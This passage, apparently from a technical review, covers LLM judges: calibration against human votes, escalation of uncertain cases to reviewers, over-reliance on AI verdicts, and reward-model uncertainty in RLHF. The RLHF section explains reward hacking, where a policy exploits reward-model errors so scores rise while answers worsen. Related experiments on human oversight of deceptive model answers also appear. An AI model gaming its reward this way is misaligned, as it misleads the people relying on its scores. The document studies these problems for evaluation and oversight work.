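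Ties also cause unnecessary escalations when a judge uses a confidence threshold. A judge that can answer only "first" or "second" should have a confidence near 0.5 on a tied pair, so the user escalates it to a human reviewer. The reviewer then reports a tie, which the judge might have done itself if the prompt had allowed it. Some of the pairs escalated in real workloads may be ties like this, and tests without ties can't show how many.

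### Calibrating to the majority or to the votes

*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) shows that when people split 60–40, the usual measure, expected calibration error against majority labels, rewards a judge for reporting a confidence close to 1 rather than 0.6.

When 60 of 100 people prefer the first answer, one judge might report 0.60 for "first" and another 0.99. Both match the majority's verdict, so both are right on every item like this.

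| | Judge reporting 0.60 | Judge reporting 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the majority label | 100% | 100% |
| Calibration error against the majority | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| Distance from the votes | 0 | 0.39 |

The last row is the measure that Baan and colleagues propose. For each item, it compares the judge's probability f for each label with the share π of people who chose that label:

distance = ½ × Σ |f − π|

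For the second judge, the distance is ½ × (|0.99 − 0.60| + |0.01 − 0.40|), or 0.39. A judge is calibrated to the votes if the distance is zero on every item.

Baan and colleagues measured calibration against the majority label on part of ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 votes per item on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They built an "oracle" that outputs the exact vote shares as its probabilities. It always picks the majority label, but its calibration error was 0.25. RoBERTa, a text classifier that was right on only 74% of the items, had an error of 0.14 and so appeared better calibrated than the oracle.

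Temperature scaling lowered RoBERTa's calibration error from 0.14 to 0.03, but its average distance from the votes fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. A team that tracked only calibration error would think it had nearly solved the problem. ChaosNLI exaggerates the effect because it includes only items on which at most three of five earlier annotators had agreed. The argument doesn't depend on the dataset or the kind of model.

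The kind of calibration a user needs depends on what counts as an error. Both judges' verdicts are correct if the goal is to tally which model most people prefer on each prompt. When used to predict whether an individual user will be satisfied, the same verdicts are wrong 40% of the time, and only the judge reporting 0.60 has a confidence that reflects this error rate.

The vote-calibrated judge can lead to unhelpful escalations, though. With a threshold of 0.9, the user would escalate all the 60–40 items. The judge's verdict on these items always matches the majority, while a single reviewer's matches it 60% of the time, so escalating them would cost money and reduce agreement with the majority.

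Calibration error also depends on whether each label records one person's vote or a majority. In Jung and colleagues' replays, each Chatbot Arena item had one human label. A judge reporting 0.60 confidence on items where people split 60–40 would match 60% of those labels, so its ordinary calibration error would be zero. With the same confidence on similar items, it would look badly underconfident against majority labels like those on the TL;DR summaries. Comparing calibration error across the two datasets therefore mixes differences in the judge's performance with differences in how researchers made the labels.

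### Two meanings of 0.60

Calibration to the votes still doesn't show which kind of doubt the judge has. Suppose the judge reports 0.60 for "first" on every item in two workloads. In workload A, people split 60–40 on each item. In workload B, people unanimously prefer the first answer on 60% of the items and the second on the rest, but the judge can't tell which items are which.

| | Workload A | Workload B |
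|---|---|---|
| Judge's confidence in "first" | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Share of all votes for "first" | 60% | 60% |
| One reviewer matches the majority | 60% | 100% |
| Two reviewers agree with each other | 52% | 100% |
| Judge's average distance from the votes | 0 | 0.48 |

The judge's doubt comes entirely from human disagreement in A and entirely from its own lack of ability in B. With a single vote per item, the two cases produce the same figures, including an AUROC of 0.5 within each. Escalating to humans is nearly pointless in A but fixes every error in B.

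The per-item distance separates judge doubt from human disagreement, but only for items that many people have already labelled. When people split 60–40 on an item, the observed share has a standard error of 22 percentage points with five votes and still about five points with 100.

### When people would accept either answer

A 60–40 split between two answers can mean two things. In one population, 60% of people accept only the first answer and 40% accept only the second. In another, 20% accept only the first, and the other 80% accept both and pick one at random when they have to choose. Half of that 80% pick the first, so the vote is also 60–40. Choosing the first answer would displease 40% of people in the first population and nobody in the second.

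Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) prove in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* that forced choices can't distinguish people who find only one rating reasonable from people who find several reasonable. They use the term "response set" for all the ratings a person finds reasonable for an item. Under their model, researchers can recover the distribution of response sets from single choices only if the instructions give every possible set its own option, such as "maybe" for items where both "yes" and "no" are reasonable.

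Forcing a choice between labels can change which judge looks best, because people and models may resolve the same doubt in opposite ways. A person who finds both labels reasonable might usually choose "not toxic", while a judge in the same position chooses "toxic". Their forced choices then disagree, although their response sets (all the labels that could reasonably apply) are the same. Across 11 rating tasks, Guerdan and colleagues report that validating judges with forced choices can select one that performs about 30% worse than the one their method selects. In their toxicity example, Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked first on forced choices and Mistral Small second to last, but Mistral Small ranked first on response sets.

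The toxicity example depends on modeled response sets because the original annotators gave only single ratings. Another version of the paper varies the assumed probability that someone who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". At 0.2 or below, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was the better choice for filtering comments. At 0.3, Mistral Small matched 84% of the human filtering decisions and Claude Sonnet 3.5 matched 55%. The example shows that the ranking can reverse, but confirming that it does would require full response sets from the annotators.

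A team that compares pairs of answers can add an "either is fine" option for both the annotators and the judge. This needs no extra annotators, and it removes some of the doubt that would otherwise look like a reason to escalate.

### Why annotators split, and which side the judge takes

Divided preferences are common in the data used to train and test chat models. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) recovered the individual votes behind two preference datasets that had published only combined labels. Annotators disagreed about which answer was better on 39% of pairs in MultiPref, which had four annotators per pair, and on 24% in HelpSteer2, where three to five annotators scored each answer separately. Both figures leave out pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference.

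Zhang and colleagues then sorted samples of the divided pairs by cause, allowing more than one cause per pair. Length was the most common cause, appearing in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. Formatting contributed to 20% and 32%, respectively, and prompts with more than one sensible reading to 20% and 22%. Even an expert reviewer could not determine which answer is right in these cases.

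But in 14% of the MultiPref sample and 24% of the HelpSteer2 sample, one of the answers contained a mistake that some annotators may have missed or weighed less heavily. An expert could still settle those pairs, so a split vote is imperfect evidence that competent people differ. Labelling the causes of disagreement also required judgement, and the researchers who did it agreed with each other only moderately (Cohen's kappa of 0.59 and 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement).

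Next, they gave the pairs to a language-model judge that could declare a tie, using the prompt from the Arena-Hard benchmark. The table shows how often it named a winner.

| Human votes | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Mostly ties | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Divided | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Divided, with strong preferences on both sides | 76.0% | 65.0% |

The judge named a winner less often when people saw a tie, but about as often on strongly divided pairs as on pairs where people agreed. People call a tie when two answers are about equally good, whereas the answers in strongly divided pairs tend to differ in some obvious way that people value differently. The judge apparently detects that difference and picks a winner. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure the judge's confidence, so we can't tell from the table how many of its verdicts on divided pairs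 a confidence threshold would have flagged.

When MultiPref's annotators were divided between an answer that complied with a sensitive request and one that refused, the judge preferred compliance in 68% of cases and refusal in 18%. It also favoured refusals that offered a solution or suggested professional help over ones that simply declined. A user who accepts such verdicts adopts a policy on refusals without choosing it. A written rule would give the user a consistent policy, but sending the pairs to whichever reviewer is free would not.

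### Can a judge predict that people will disagree?

Zhang and colleagues found that the gap between a standard reward model's scores for two answers did not separate pairs that strongly divided people from pairs where people agreed. A small gap should suggest a close call, but the gaps tended to be at least as large on the divided pairs. The AUROC was between 0.400 and 0.494 for every standard model, slightly worse than chance.

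Training on the individual votes worked better. One model trained this way gives each answer a mean score and a spread, and classifies annotators as divided on a pair when the means are close relative to the spreads. Its AUROC was 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2. Another model predicts how many annotators will give an answer each score from 1 to 5, and flags answers likely to get both 1s and 5s. Its AUROC on HelpSteer2 was 0.648. The first model was no worse than the standard ones at picking the preferred answer, and the second was only slightly worse.

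An AUROC of 0.648 is too low for sorting individual items. If the scores in both groups are normally distributed with equal variance, a cut-off equally accurate for both groups would classify about 61% of each correctly, compared with 50% by chance. These models were also separating pairs on which annotators disagreed from pairs on which they agreed in general. An escalation system has to do this among items on which the judge is already unsure, which could well be harder.

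*LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) compares human and model judgements as distributions and finds that the models capture the labels but not the uncertainty. It also cites a study by Ni and colleagues in which language models generally struggled to predict human disagreement across several tasks.

*How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) reports more encouraging results. It offered models two opposing answers and a third option, "Unknown/Hard to Say". For most models, the most common mismatch with an individual annotator was choosing the third option when the annotator had taken a side, and the models hesitated on the same dimensions of the questions as people did. An explicit option for doubt may therefore reveal information that a forced choice hides. But a judge that hesitates more than people do will also escalate items that any one of them would have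 decided.

Disagreement between models is another possible signal. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that models disagree with each other much more on texts that divide human coders, and that each model's agreement with people falls sharply on those texts. But models also disagree when some of them lack the ability to do the task, so disagreement alone doesn't show whether the text would divide people or some of the models are weak. Agreement between models can mislead too, because correlated errors can leave a large panel with only a few effective votes, as *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes.

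Human agreement also does not guarantee that a judge will do well. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) reports on conversation turns that five people rated. When only two of the five chose the winning score, human agreement was 0.47 and the judge's agreement with that score was 0.34. When three or four chose it, human agreement rose to 0.69, but the judge's rose only to 0.38. The relationship looks weak in these numbers, although the paper describes the judge's performance as heavily correlated with human agreement. Much of the judge's error on the clearer items must come from a lack of ability or from using the scale differently from the raters.

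### Routing the two kinds of doubt

Judge doubt and human disagreement are worth routing separately because they call for different responses. An item that is too hard for the judge should go to a stronger judge or an expert, while an item that divides people needs several votes, a recorded tie or a rule about which answer the team prefers. The cascade tests fit this pattern. GPT-6 corrected most of JEV's errors on JudgeBench, but other models mostly repeated JEV's confident errors on Rao and Callison-Burch's rubric judgements, where the human raters had often disagreed.

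For benchmarks of general ability, Zhang and colleagues propose a simpler policy of finding and removing divisive prompts. They ranked the prompts in WildBench, a set of real user requests, by predicted divisiveness and read the top 50. For 21 of these, some models complied and others refused, and 8 were underspecified. The ranking is a useful way to find prompts for a person to inspect, but removing them has the same drawback as abstention, because the benchmark then covers only the part of the workload on which people agree.

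The case against separate routes for hard questions and matters of taste is that nobody can yet reliably tell them apart. Treating a matter of taste as a hard question wastes an expert's time, but the reverse mistake is worse, because the system records a wrong answer as a legitimate preference and nobody looks at it again. That mistake could be common, since many of the items on which Jung and colleagues' judges abstained had a clear human answer.

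A team can estimate how much of its escalated work reflects judge doubt rather than human disagreement, without classifying each item, by sending a random sample to two reviewers who work independently. The reviewers would agree half the time on items where either of two answers is equally likely, and nearly always on items with a clear answer. Jung and colleagues' majority shares imply that two of their annotators would agree on at least 63% of the abstained items. With 200 sampled items, the standard error of this rate is about 3.5 percentage points, which is precise enough to show whether most escalated items have a clear answer. Reviewers could also agree because they made the same mistake, so the sample should include some items that an expert has checked.

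For individual items, it is safer to assume that each has an answer until capable reviewers disagree about it. Identifying divided items this way is slow, because a few reviewers can agree by chance. If reviewers as a whole are split 60–40 on an item, two picked at random will agree 52% of the time, and three will all agree 28% of the time.

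## Experiments with the people who receive escalated cases

Like any fallback, human reviewers add their own mistakes to the total, so a guarantee about accepted verdicts doesn't extend to the whole system:

total error = coverage × accepted-set error + human share × human error on escalated items

Suppose a judge accepts 60% of items and is wrong on 10% of those, while reviewers are wrong on 18.5% (an invented figure) of the other 40%. The overall error rate is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 18.5%, or 13.4%, and more than half of the errors come from the reviewers.

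With these reviewers and the same coverage, the accepted-set error would have to fall to 4.3% for the overall error to reach 10%. A stricter threshold can lower the accepted-set error, but it also lowers coverage, so the reviewers get more items. If they are wrong on the additional items more often than the judge was, the overall error rises.

Escalated items are usually harder than average, so testing reviewers on a random sample of all items will tend to overstate how well they handle escalated ones.

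### When a fallible reviewer is worth asking

Chow's rule can allow for a reviewer who makes mistakes. If the reviewer is wrong with probability h, accepting a verdict with confidence q is no dearer than escalating it when

q ≥ 1 − h − C_escalate / C_error.

With a penalty of 10 for an error and 1 for a review, the threshold is 0.9 for a perfect reviewer and 0.715 for one who errs 18.5% of the time. A review lowers the expected total penalty only if the reviewer's chance of being right exceeds the judge's by more than C_escalate / C_error, which is 10 percentage points here.

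This gives a single threshold only if h is the same for every item. But many items that are hard for the judge are also hard for people. Here is an invented workload with the same penalties.

| Judge's chance of being right | Reviewer's chance of being right | Reviewer's advantage | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.01 | Accept |
| 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.08 | Accept |
| 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.15 | Escalate |
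| 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.05 | Accept |

The judge is least sure about the items in the bottom row, but the reviewer is hardly better at them than the judge is, so a review there costs more than it saves. Any confidence threshold that escalates the third row also escalates the fourth. A team with items like these needs to know both where its judge does badly and where its reviewers do well.

### A fact-checking experiment

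Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the most detailed test of this division of labour in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). They used 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. The task was to decide whether each sentence was accurate. Three raters specially trained in fact-checking had already labelled every sentence, and their majority vote was the reference label.

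The AI judge was Gemini 1.5 Pro, fine-tuned to split a sentence into claims, search the web, quote evidence, reason about each claim and give a verdict. The team sampled it 50 times per sentence, threw out badly formatted samples and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of the remaining samples that gave this verdict.

The human raters came from Prolific, a website that recruits paid participants for research. They could search the web, but Jain and colleagues hadn't selected them for skill at fact-checking. In the first wave, 475 people rated sentences without AI help, giving an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence. The team then used the AI's verdict where its confidence was above 0.62 and the human majority vote elsewhere.

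| Source of the verdict | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences | Accuracy on the 280 with low AI confidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| People alone, majority vote | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| AI when confident, people otherwise | 89.3% | 71.3% |

People were worse than the AI overall but better on the 15% of sentences where it was unsure, so the combination beat both. (The paper's appendix gives 84.7% instead of 80.6% for the first-wave majority vote, without explaining the difference.)

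These numbers imply that the AI was wrong on about 7.6% of the sentences it kept. The total-error formula then gives 85.4% × 7.6% + 14.6% × 28.7%, or 10.7%, which matches the reported accuracy of 89.3%. Most of that error came from the AI's confident verdicts, which the reviewers never saw, so even perfect reviewers would have lowered the total only to 6.5%.

The team picked the threshold of 0.62 on the same sentences it used to measure accuracy, so the 89.3% is somewhat optimistic. But a range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone. In a later wave, combining new human ratings with the AI's verdicts at the same threshold gave 90.3% accuracy. That is reassuring about the human ratings, but the sentences and the AI's verdicts had not changed.

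### What reviewers should see

A reviewer who gets an escalated item could also see the judge's verdict, its confidence, its reasoning or just the evidence it found. In a second wave, Jain and colleagues compared nine such displays with no help. Each of the ten conditions had its own group of about 72 people, who rated only sentences on which the AI's confidence was 0.75 or lower. This is closer to a real review queue than the first wave, in which people rated everything.

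The results for the 280 low-confidence sentences show a clear trade-off. These figures are averages over individual ratings, without voting.

| What the raters saw | All 280 | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

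(The 45% isn't in the paper's text. It follows from the other two numbers in the row and the AI's accuracy of 60.5%.)

The last row is an example of over-reliance. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did much better when the AI was right, but much worse when it was wrong, falling below chance. Raters who saw only the search results and quotes improved less when the AI was right but did no worse when it was wrong.

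Adding the AI's confidence score didn't prevent over-reliance. Raters who saw the verdict and its confidence, but no evidence or reasoning, also did significantly worse than unassisted raters on cases where the AI was wrong. The drop was smaller and not statistically significant for raters who saw only the verdict. Two other displays made little difference. Raters averaged 68.7% accuracy with search results without selected quotes, and 64.9% with a "debate" that showed two AI write-ups arguing for opposite verdicts. The debate had about twice as much text as the next longest display, so many raters may have ignored it.

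Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict over-relied on them, even though the instructions warned in several places that the AI could be misleading. Raters who saw both still over-relied on them in a separate test, where the team offered a bonus equal to an hour's pay to anyone who got at least 80% of ratings right.

These results depend on the AI being unsure. Showing its full reasoning and verdict gained about 15 points where it was right and lost about 16 where it was wrong, so the gains and losses cancel out when the AI is right a little over half the time. It was right on 60.5% of the escalated sentences, so the average gain was small. If the same gains and losses applied to the whole dataset, where it was right 87.7% of the time, the average gain would be much larger. A team that tests review screens on ordinary items could therefore choose the wrong one for escalated items.

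The advantage of showing only evidence is less certain than it looks in the table. Its p-value against no help was 0.023, but the team compared nine displays with that baseline. With a Bonferroni correction for nine comparisons, the p-value would have to be below about 0.006 to be significant. The evidence that verdicts and reasoning cause over-reliance is much stronger, with p-values below 0.001.

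### Reviewers who improve with practice

The second wave had too few ratings per sentence for voting, so Jain and colleagues repeated the evidence-only condition with 264 people. Individual ratings on the 280 sentences were right 75.1% of the time, and majority votes were right 84.5% of the time. Combining these votes with the AI's confident verdicts gave 91.3% accuracy, the best result in the paper. This was two percentage points higher than combining the AI's confident verdicts with votes from unassisted raters.

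But the unassisted ratings in that comparison came from the first wave, and many people had practised since. A third wave gives a fairer comparison because the assisted and unassisted conditions ran at the same time. Unassisted raters were now right on 74.1% of the 280 sentences, almost the same as the evidence-assisted raters earlier. The combination reached 90.3% with unassisted votes and 90.5% with evidence-assisted ones. Most of the two-point gain may therefore have come from practice rather than the evidence display.

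The more complete displays now reduced raters' accuracy. Raters who saw the AI's evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence were right on 70.0% of the 280 sentences, four percentage points below the unassisted group. By then, raters could lose more accuracy by following an AI that was right only 60.5% of the time.

The raters came from the same pool but weren't all the same people, so some of the improvement could be due to weaker raters dropping out. Either way, a reviewer error rate measured one month may be wrong by the next. The rise in accuracy from 67.3% to 74.1% lowers h by nearly seven points, which raises the threshold in the cost rule by the same amount.

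Voting improved accuracy more reliably than any display. Among evidence-assisted raters, it cut the error rate on the 280 sentences from 24.9% to 15.5%, using roughly five ratings per sentence. With the earlier penalties of 10 for an error and 1 for a review, voting would reduce the average error penalty by 0.94 per sentence but add about 4 in review penalties. A vote of this size is worthwhile only if the penalty for an error is more than about 40 times the penalty for a review.

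### Tests on a wider range of tasks

Fact-checking may be unusually well suited to escalation, because anyone with a search engine can check a simple claim. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar system on expert science questions, long documents, factual questions and deception detection. The AI was GPT-5-mini, and more than 420 Prolific participants gave the human answers.

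On 952 test items, GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time and the human majority vote 49.9%. The best way of routing items between them reached 69.3%, 0.4 points above GPT-5-mini alone. The team estimates that the study had only about a 5% chance of detecting a gain that small, so the result is compatible with no gain.

People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items, so even perfect routing could have raised accuracy by no more than about nine points. The AI's confidence also didn't identify those items well, and on the three deception datasets its AUROC was about 0.5, no better than chance.

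The team looked separately at 122 test items on which the AI was least confident within each dataset, the group a threshold would escalate first. GPT-5-mini was right on 37.7% of these items, but people were right 28.4% of the time, so sending all of them to a single reviewer would have made the results worse. These items resemble the bottom row of the invented table, except that the reviewer's advantage is negative.

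Still, people knew the answer to a good number of these items that the AI got wrong. If someone could always have picked the right answer when either the AI or the human majority had it, accuracy would have been 53.3%. But the AI's low confidence alone couldn't show which items people would get right.

All the participants were lay people, which matters most for material such as GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The human majority got 44.3% of those right, compared with 68.2% for the AI. A chemist might do much better on the chemistry questions, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that using experts could change the results. Their findings are a reason to avoid sending specialist questions to a general crowd, but they don't rule out sending them to experts.

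Shi, Christ and colleagues (October 2026) followed this up in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collecting 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items about subjects such as deceptive answers, unsafe plans by AI agents and bias. This time people and AI were nearly equally accurate, with the vote of three unassisted raters right on 62.5% of items and Claude Sonnet on 65.3%.

People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of items, and the reverse was true on 15.5%. A perfect router between the two would have reached 78.0% accuracy. Errors were less correlated between people and models (0.41) than between Sonnet and Gemini (0.60). A person could therefore, in principle, correct more of a model's mistakes than a second model could, which is a good reason to end a cascade with a person.

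The routers Shi and colleagues tested captured almost none of this potential. They tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence signal, calibration method and human–AI pairing, with several routing rules for each. Even when they used the test results to pick the best rule for each combination, the average accuracy was 0.3 points below that of the better single source. Sonnet's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.73 and agreement among human raters had one of 0.64, so both gave some warning of errors. Rescaling the confidence scores improved calibration but didn't consistently help tell right answers from wrong ones.

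Many of these routing rules also wouldn't save any human work. A rule that picks the more confident of the AI and the person needs the person's confidence, so the person must already have answered. Such rules can improve verdicts when a person reviews every case, but deciding which cases to send to a person requires a signal that is available before a person has looked at them.

### How help can remove useful corrections

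Shi and colleagues also tested two kinds of AI help. In one, raters saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet with a short rationale for each. The answers appeared in random order, and the screen didn't show which one Sonnet preferred. In the other, Gemini split the task into smaller questions, filled in the answers it was confident about, and left the rest to the rater.

| Help | Overall human accuracy | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where the AI was wrong |
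|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers (Sonnet) | 62.5% → 61.7% | up 7.3 points | 36.7% → 20.6% |
| Smaller questions (Gemini) | 62.5% → 64.5% | up 11.5 points | 36.2% → 21.8% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but people corrected far fewer of the AI's mistakes. With the candidate answers, the share of all items on which people were right and Sonnet was wrong fell from 12.7% to about 7%. The first column doesn't show this loss, which matters a lot when the reviewer's job is to catch the judge's errors.

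Hiding which answer Sonnet preferred didn't stop people from choosing it. On Liar's Bench, a set of honest and deceptive model answers, raters who chose one of the listed candidates picked the correct one only 11% of the time when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another candidate was right. The explanations may have revealed Sonnet's preference, or people may also have found the wrong answer more plausible.

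These comparisons are weaker than those in the fact-checking experiment because they are observational, so differences between the groups could explain part of the change. The assistants also couldn't search the web, while the AI whose answers served for comparison could on two of the datasets. On one of those, a set of factual questions called FACTS, accuracy fell by 26.3 points with the candidate answers. Some of that loss is probably due to worse advice rather than over-reliance.

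Xu and colleagues found a milder version of the same pattern. On the low-confidence items, showing people the AI's two most likely answers raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. Accuracy rose 17.4 points where the AI was right and 5.3 points where it was wrong, and only the first gain was statistically significant. People improved mainly by adopting answers the AI already had, though they didn't get worse at catching errors.

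Splitting a task into parts can also obscure the main question. In the same study, this kind of help raised accuracy on long documents and factual questions but did not improve deception detection. For example, given a suspicious conversation about gardening, the AI might create subtasks about the gardening advice but none about whether the assistant in the conversation was acting deceptively.

These studies suggest that the safest design for a review screen is to show the item and the evidence first and leave out the judge's verdict. Another option is to ask reviewers for their own verdict before showing them the judge's. Shi and colleagues suggest this based on earlier research but didn't test it.

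### Learning to defer

Learning to defer compares the judge's chance of being right with the reviewer's, and sends a case to a person only if that person is likely to do better. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) train a single model that can either answer or hand the decision to an expert, and that adapts to the expert's strengths. Their training loss extends cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers. It is consistent, which means that minimising it leads to the best division of work, given enough data and a flexible enough model.

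For a choice between two answers, the model has three outputs, "first", "second" and "defer", whose probabilities sum to one. In its basic form, the loss on a training item is

loss = −ln p(correct answer) − m × ln p(defer)

where m is 1 if the person got that item right and 0 otherwise. The first term rewards the model for knowing the answer, and the second rewards it for deferring on items that the person gets right.

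Suppose that on items like the two summaries of the landlord quarrel, the correct answer is "first" with probability 0.72. If the reviewer is right with probability r, the average loss is lowest when the three outputs are in the proportions 0.72 : 0.28 : r, so "defer" is the largest output only if r is above 0.72. A model trained this way would decide the item itself if r is 0.65 and defer if r is 0.80. A confidence threshold would treat both situations the same, because the model's own chance of being right is 0.72 in each.

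A team that uses a commercial judge usually can't retrain it, but can apply the same idea with two small separate models. One estimates the probability that the judge is right, and the other estimates the probability that a reviewer would be right. The team escalates an item if the reviewer's probability exceeds the judge's by more than C_escalate / C_error, as in the cost rule.

Either approach requires more data than a threshold on the judge's confidence, which needs no separate reviewer answers. Each training item needs a reviewer's answer, a reference label more reliable than the reviewer, and either the judge's verdict or the information to produce it. The reviewers also have to be the kind of people who will handle the escalated cases, and they should see the same screen those people will use, since the display can change their accuracy by many points.

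The team can't tell from records of past escalations whether people would have done better than the judge on the items it didn't escalate, because the records contain no human reviews of those items. The team therefore has to send some of them to reviewers too. Estimating a reviewer accuracy of about 70% to within five points, with 95% confidence, takes about 320 reviewed items. Doing this separately for five ranges of judge confidence takes about 1,600.

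Results so far are modest. Shi and colleagues trained small classifiers on the internal states of Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model, to predict from the question alone whether to use the person's answer or the AI's. The gains varied by dataset, and none of their methods that read the model's internals consistently beat relying only on the better of the two. Jain and colleagues point out that methods for learning to defer usually assume the human does not change. Their raters improved a lot between waves, so a router trained on the first wave would have underestimated them by the third.

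### When the reference label is wrong

Every human error rate in these experiments depends on the reference labels being right. Li and colleagues checked labels in a blinded audit, which also supplied the corrected HaluEval error counts. One team member rechecked 163 items that JEV or GPT-6 had got wrong according to the labels, along with 20 control items. A language model then flagged some of the decisions for one of the paper's authors to settle.

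The clearest problem was in HaluEval. Both judges appeared to get the same 26 of the 240 sampled answers wrong, but for 24 of them, the audit found that the evidence didn't support the label. If the audit is right, at least 10% of the labels in the sample were wrong, and a reviewer who followed the evidence perfectly would have an apparent error rate of at least 10%. A team with a 10% error target might conclude that its reviewers were the problem.

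JudgeBench's labels held up better in the audit. JEV and GPT-6 disagreed on 69 JudgeBench pairs, and GPT-6 matched the labels on 60 of them. The audit supported GPT-6 on 57 pairs and JEV on one, and was inconclusive on the other 11.

One person did the initial adjudication, so the audit can't show how often a second person would have agreed. It also covered few items on which both judges matched the label. If some of those labels were wrong too, the audit would have missed most of them, and the judges' corrected scores would be too high.

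A team can use the same approach to find doubtful labels with little work, by rechecking any item on which two different judges contradict the label. But it shouldn't automatically replace the label with the judges' verdict. On Rao and Callison-Burch's scoring tasks, several models confidently agreed on an answer that differed from the human raters', and the raters may well have been right on many of those items.

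## Training runs in which an unsure reward model asks for help

A judge's mistake in an evaluation makes one comparison wrong, but a mistake during training also affects later answers. In reinforcement learning, a language model generates answers, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that answers with high scores become more likely. A run needs far more scores than people can provide, so developers usually train a reward model on human comparisons to do the scoring. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, the reward. Researchers call the language model in training the policy, and the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

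Training favours answers that the reward model overrates. Suppose the policy writes 16 equally good answers to a prompt, and the reward model's errors on them are independent, with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the 16 rewards will be too high by about 1.8 on average. If the errors also follow a pattern, such as extra reward for long answers, the policy learns it. Its answers then become less like the ones the reward model was trained on, and the rewards become less reliable. The reward can keep rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call reward hacking or overoptimization.

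*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty estimates for reward models from ETH Zurich, describes training runs that subtract a penalty from uncertain rewards and others that leave uncertain samples out, which is the training equivalent of abstaining. Both methods keep the policy close to familiar answers, but they also discourage good answers that are unfamiliar. Developers can instead get labels for the uncertain samples from a person or a stronger judge.

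### Estimating a reward model's uncertainty

Most reward models turn two rewards into a preference with the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the clumsy summary of the landlord quarrel gets a reward of 1.50 and the fluent one gets 0.56, the difference is 0.94, which gives a probability of 0.72 that a person would prefer the clumsy one. This probability alone doesn't show whether people disagree about the pair or the reward model wasn't trained on anything like it.

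An ensemble can help separate the two. Developers train several reward models that differ in their starting weights or training samples and measure how much the models' predictions vary. Here are invented predictions for two pairs.

| Pair | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord summaries | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.0004 |
| Answers in an unfamiliar style | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.72 | 0.15 |

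A confidence threshold would treat these pairs the same. But the three models agree about the first pair and disagree about the second, so one more human label would teach them little on the first and much more on the second. Ensemble members are often small networks on top of one shared language model, which saves computation. The weakness of ensembles is that members trained on the same labels can agree on the same wrong answer.

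Another approach measures how far a pair is from the training data. A special last layer compares the pair's hidden state with those of the training pairs and returns a number that grows with distance. This takes one model and one pass, but a pair can be close to the training data and still get the wrong reward.

Developers can also train the reward model to predict a variance along with each reward. Zhang and colleagues did this to find pairs that people disagree on. *RewardUQ* describes this variance as noise in human preferences rather than a gap in the model's knowledge.

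The choice of method may matter less than the reward model's size and starting weights, which had the largest effect in *RewardUQ*'s comparison of common ensemble and Bayesian methods. Most earlier studies started from a general-purpose language model and would probably have done better with one already tuned to predict rewards.

### People comparing clips of robots and Atari games

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) is both the oldest and the best test with real people. The team trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents without showing them the score. Contractors watched two clips of one to two seconds each and chose the one in which better things happened. They could also click "tie" or "can't tell", and the team discarded the comparisons marked "can't tell".

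The policy trained against the current reward model while contractors compared more pairs of clips and the reward model trained on their comparisons. The team chose which pairs to show the contractors by sampling ten times as many as it needed and keeping those on which an ensemble of three reward models disagreed most, measured by the variance of their predicted preferences.

Robots trained with 700 human comparisons per task did nearly as well as those trained with the true reward. Human labels ranged from half as efficient to equally efficient compared with synthetic labels computed from the true reward, depending on the task, and on one task they were better. The Atari games used 5,500 comparisons each, and the results were more mixed. Contractors needed three to five seconds per comparison, so a run took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

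But it's unclear how much the uncertainty estimate contributed. When the team repeated the experiments with synthetic labels and picked the pairs at random, they found that choosing by variance had made performance worse on some tasks. They call the variance a crude approximation and would have preferred to estimate how useful each answer would be. Disagreement can be high on a pair that has little to do with playing well, so labeling it improves the reward model without improving the policy.

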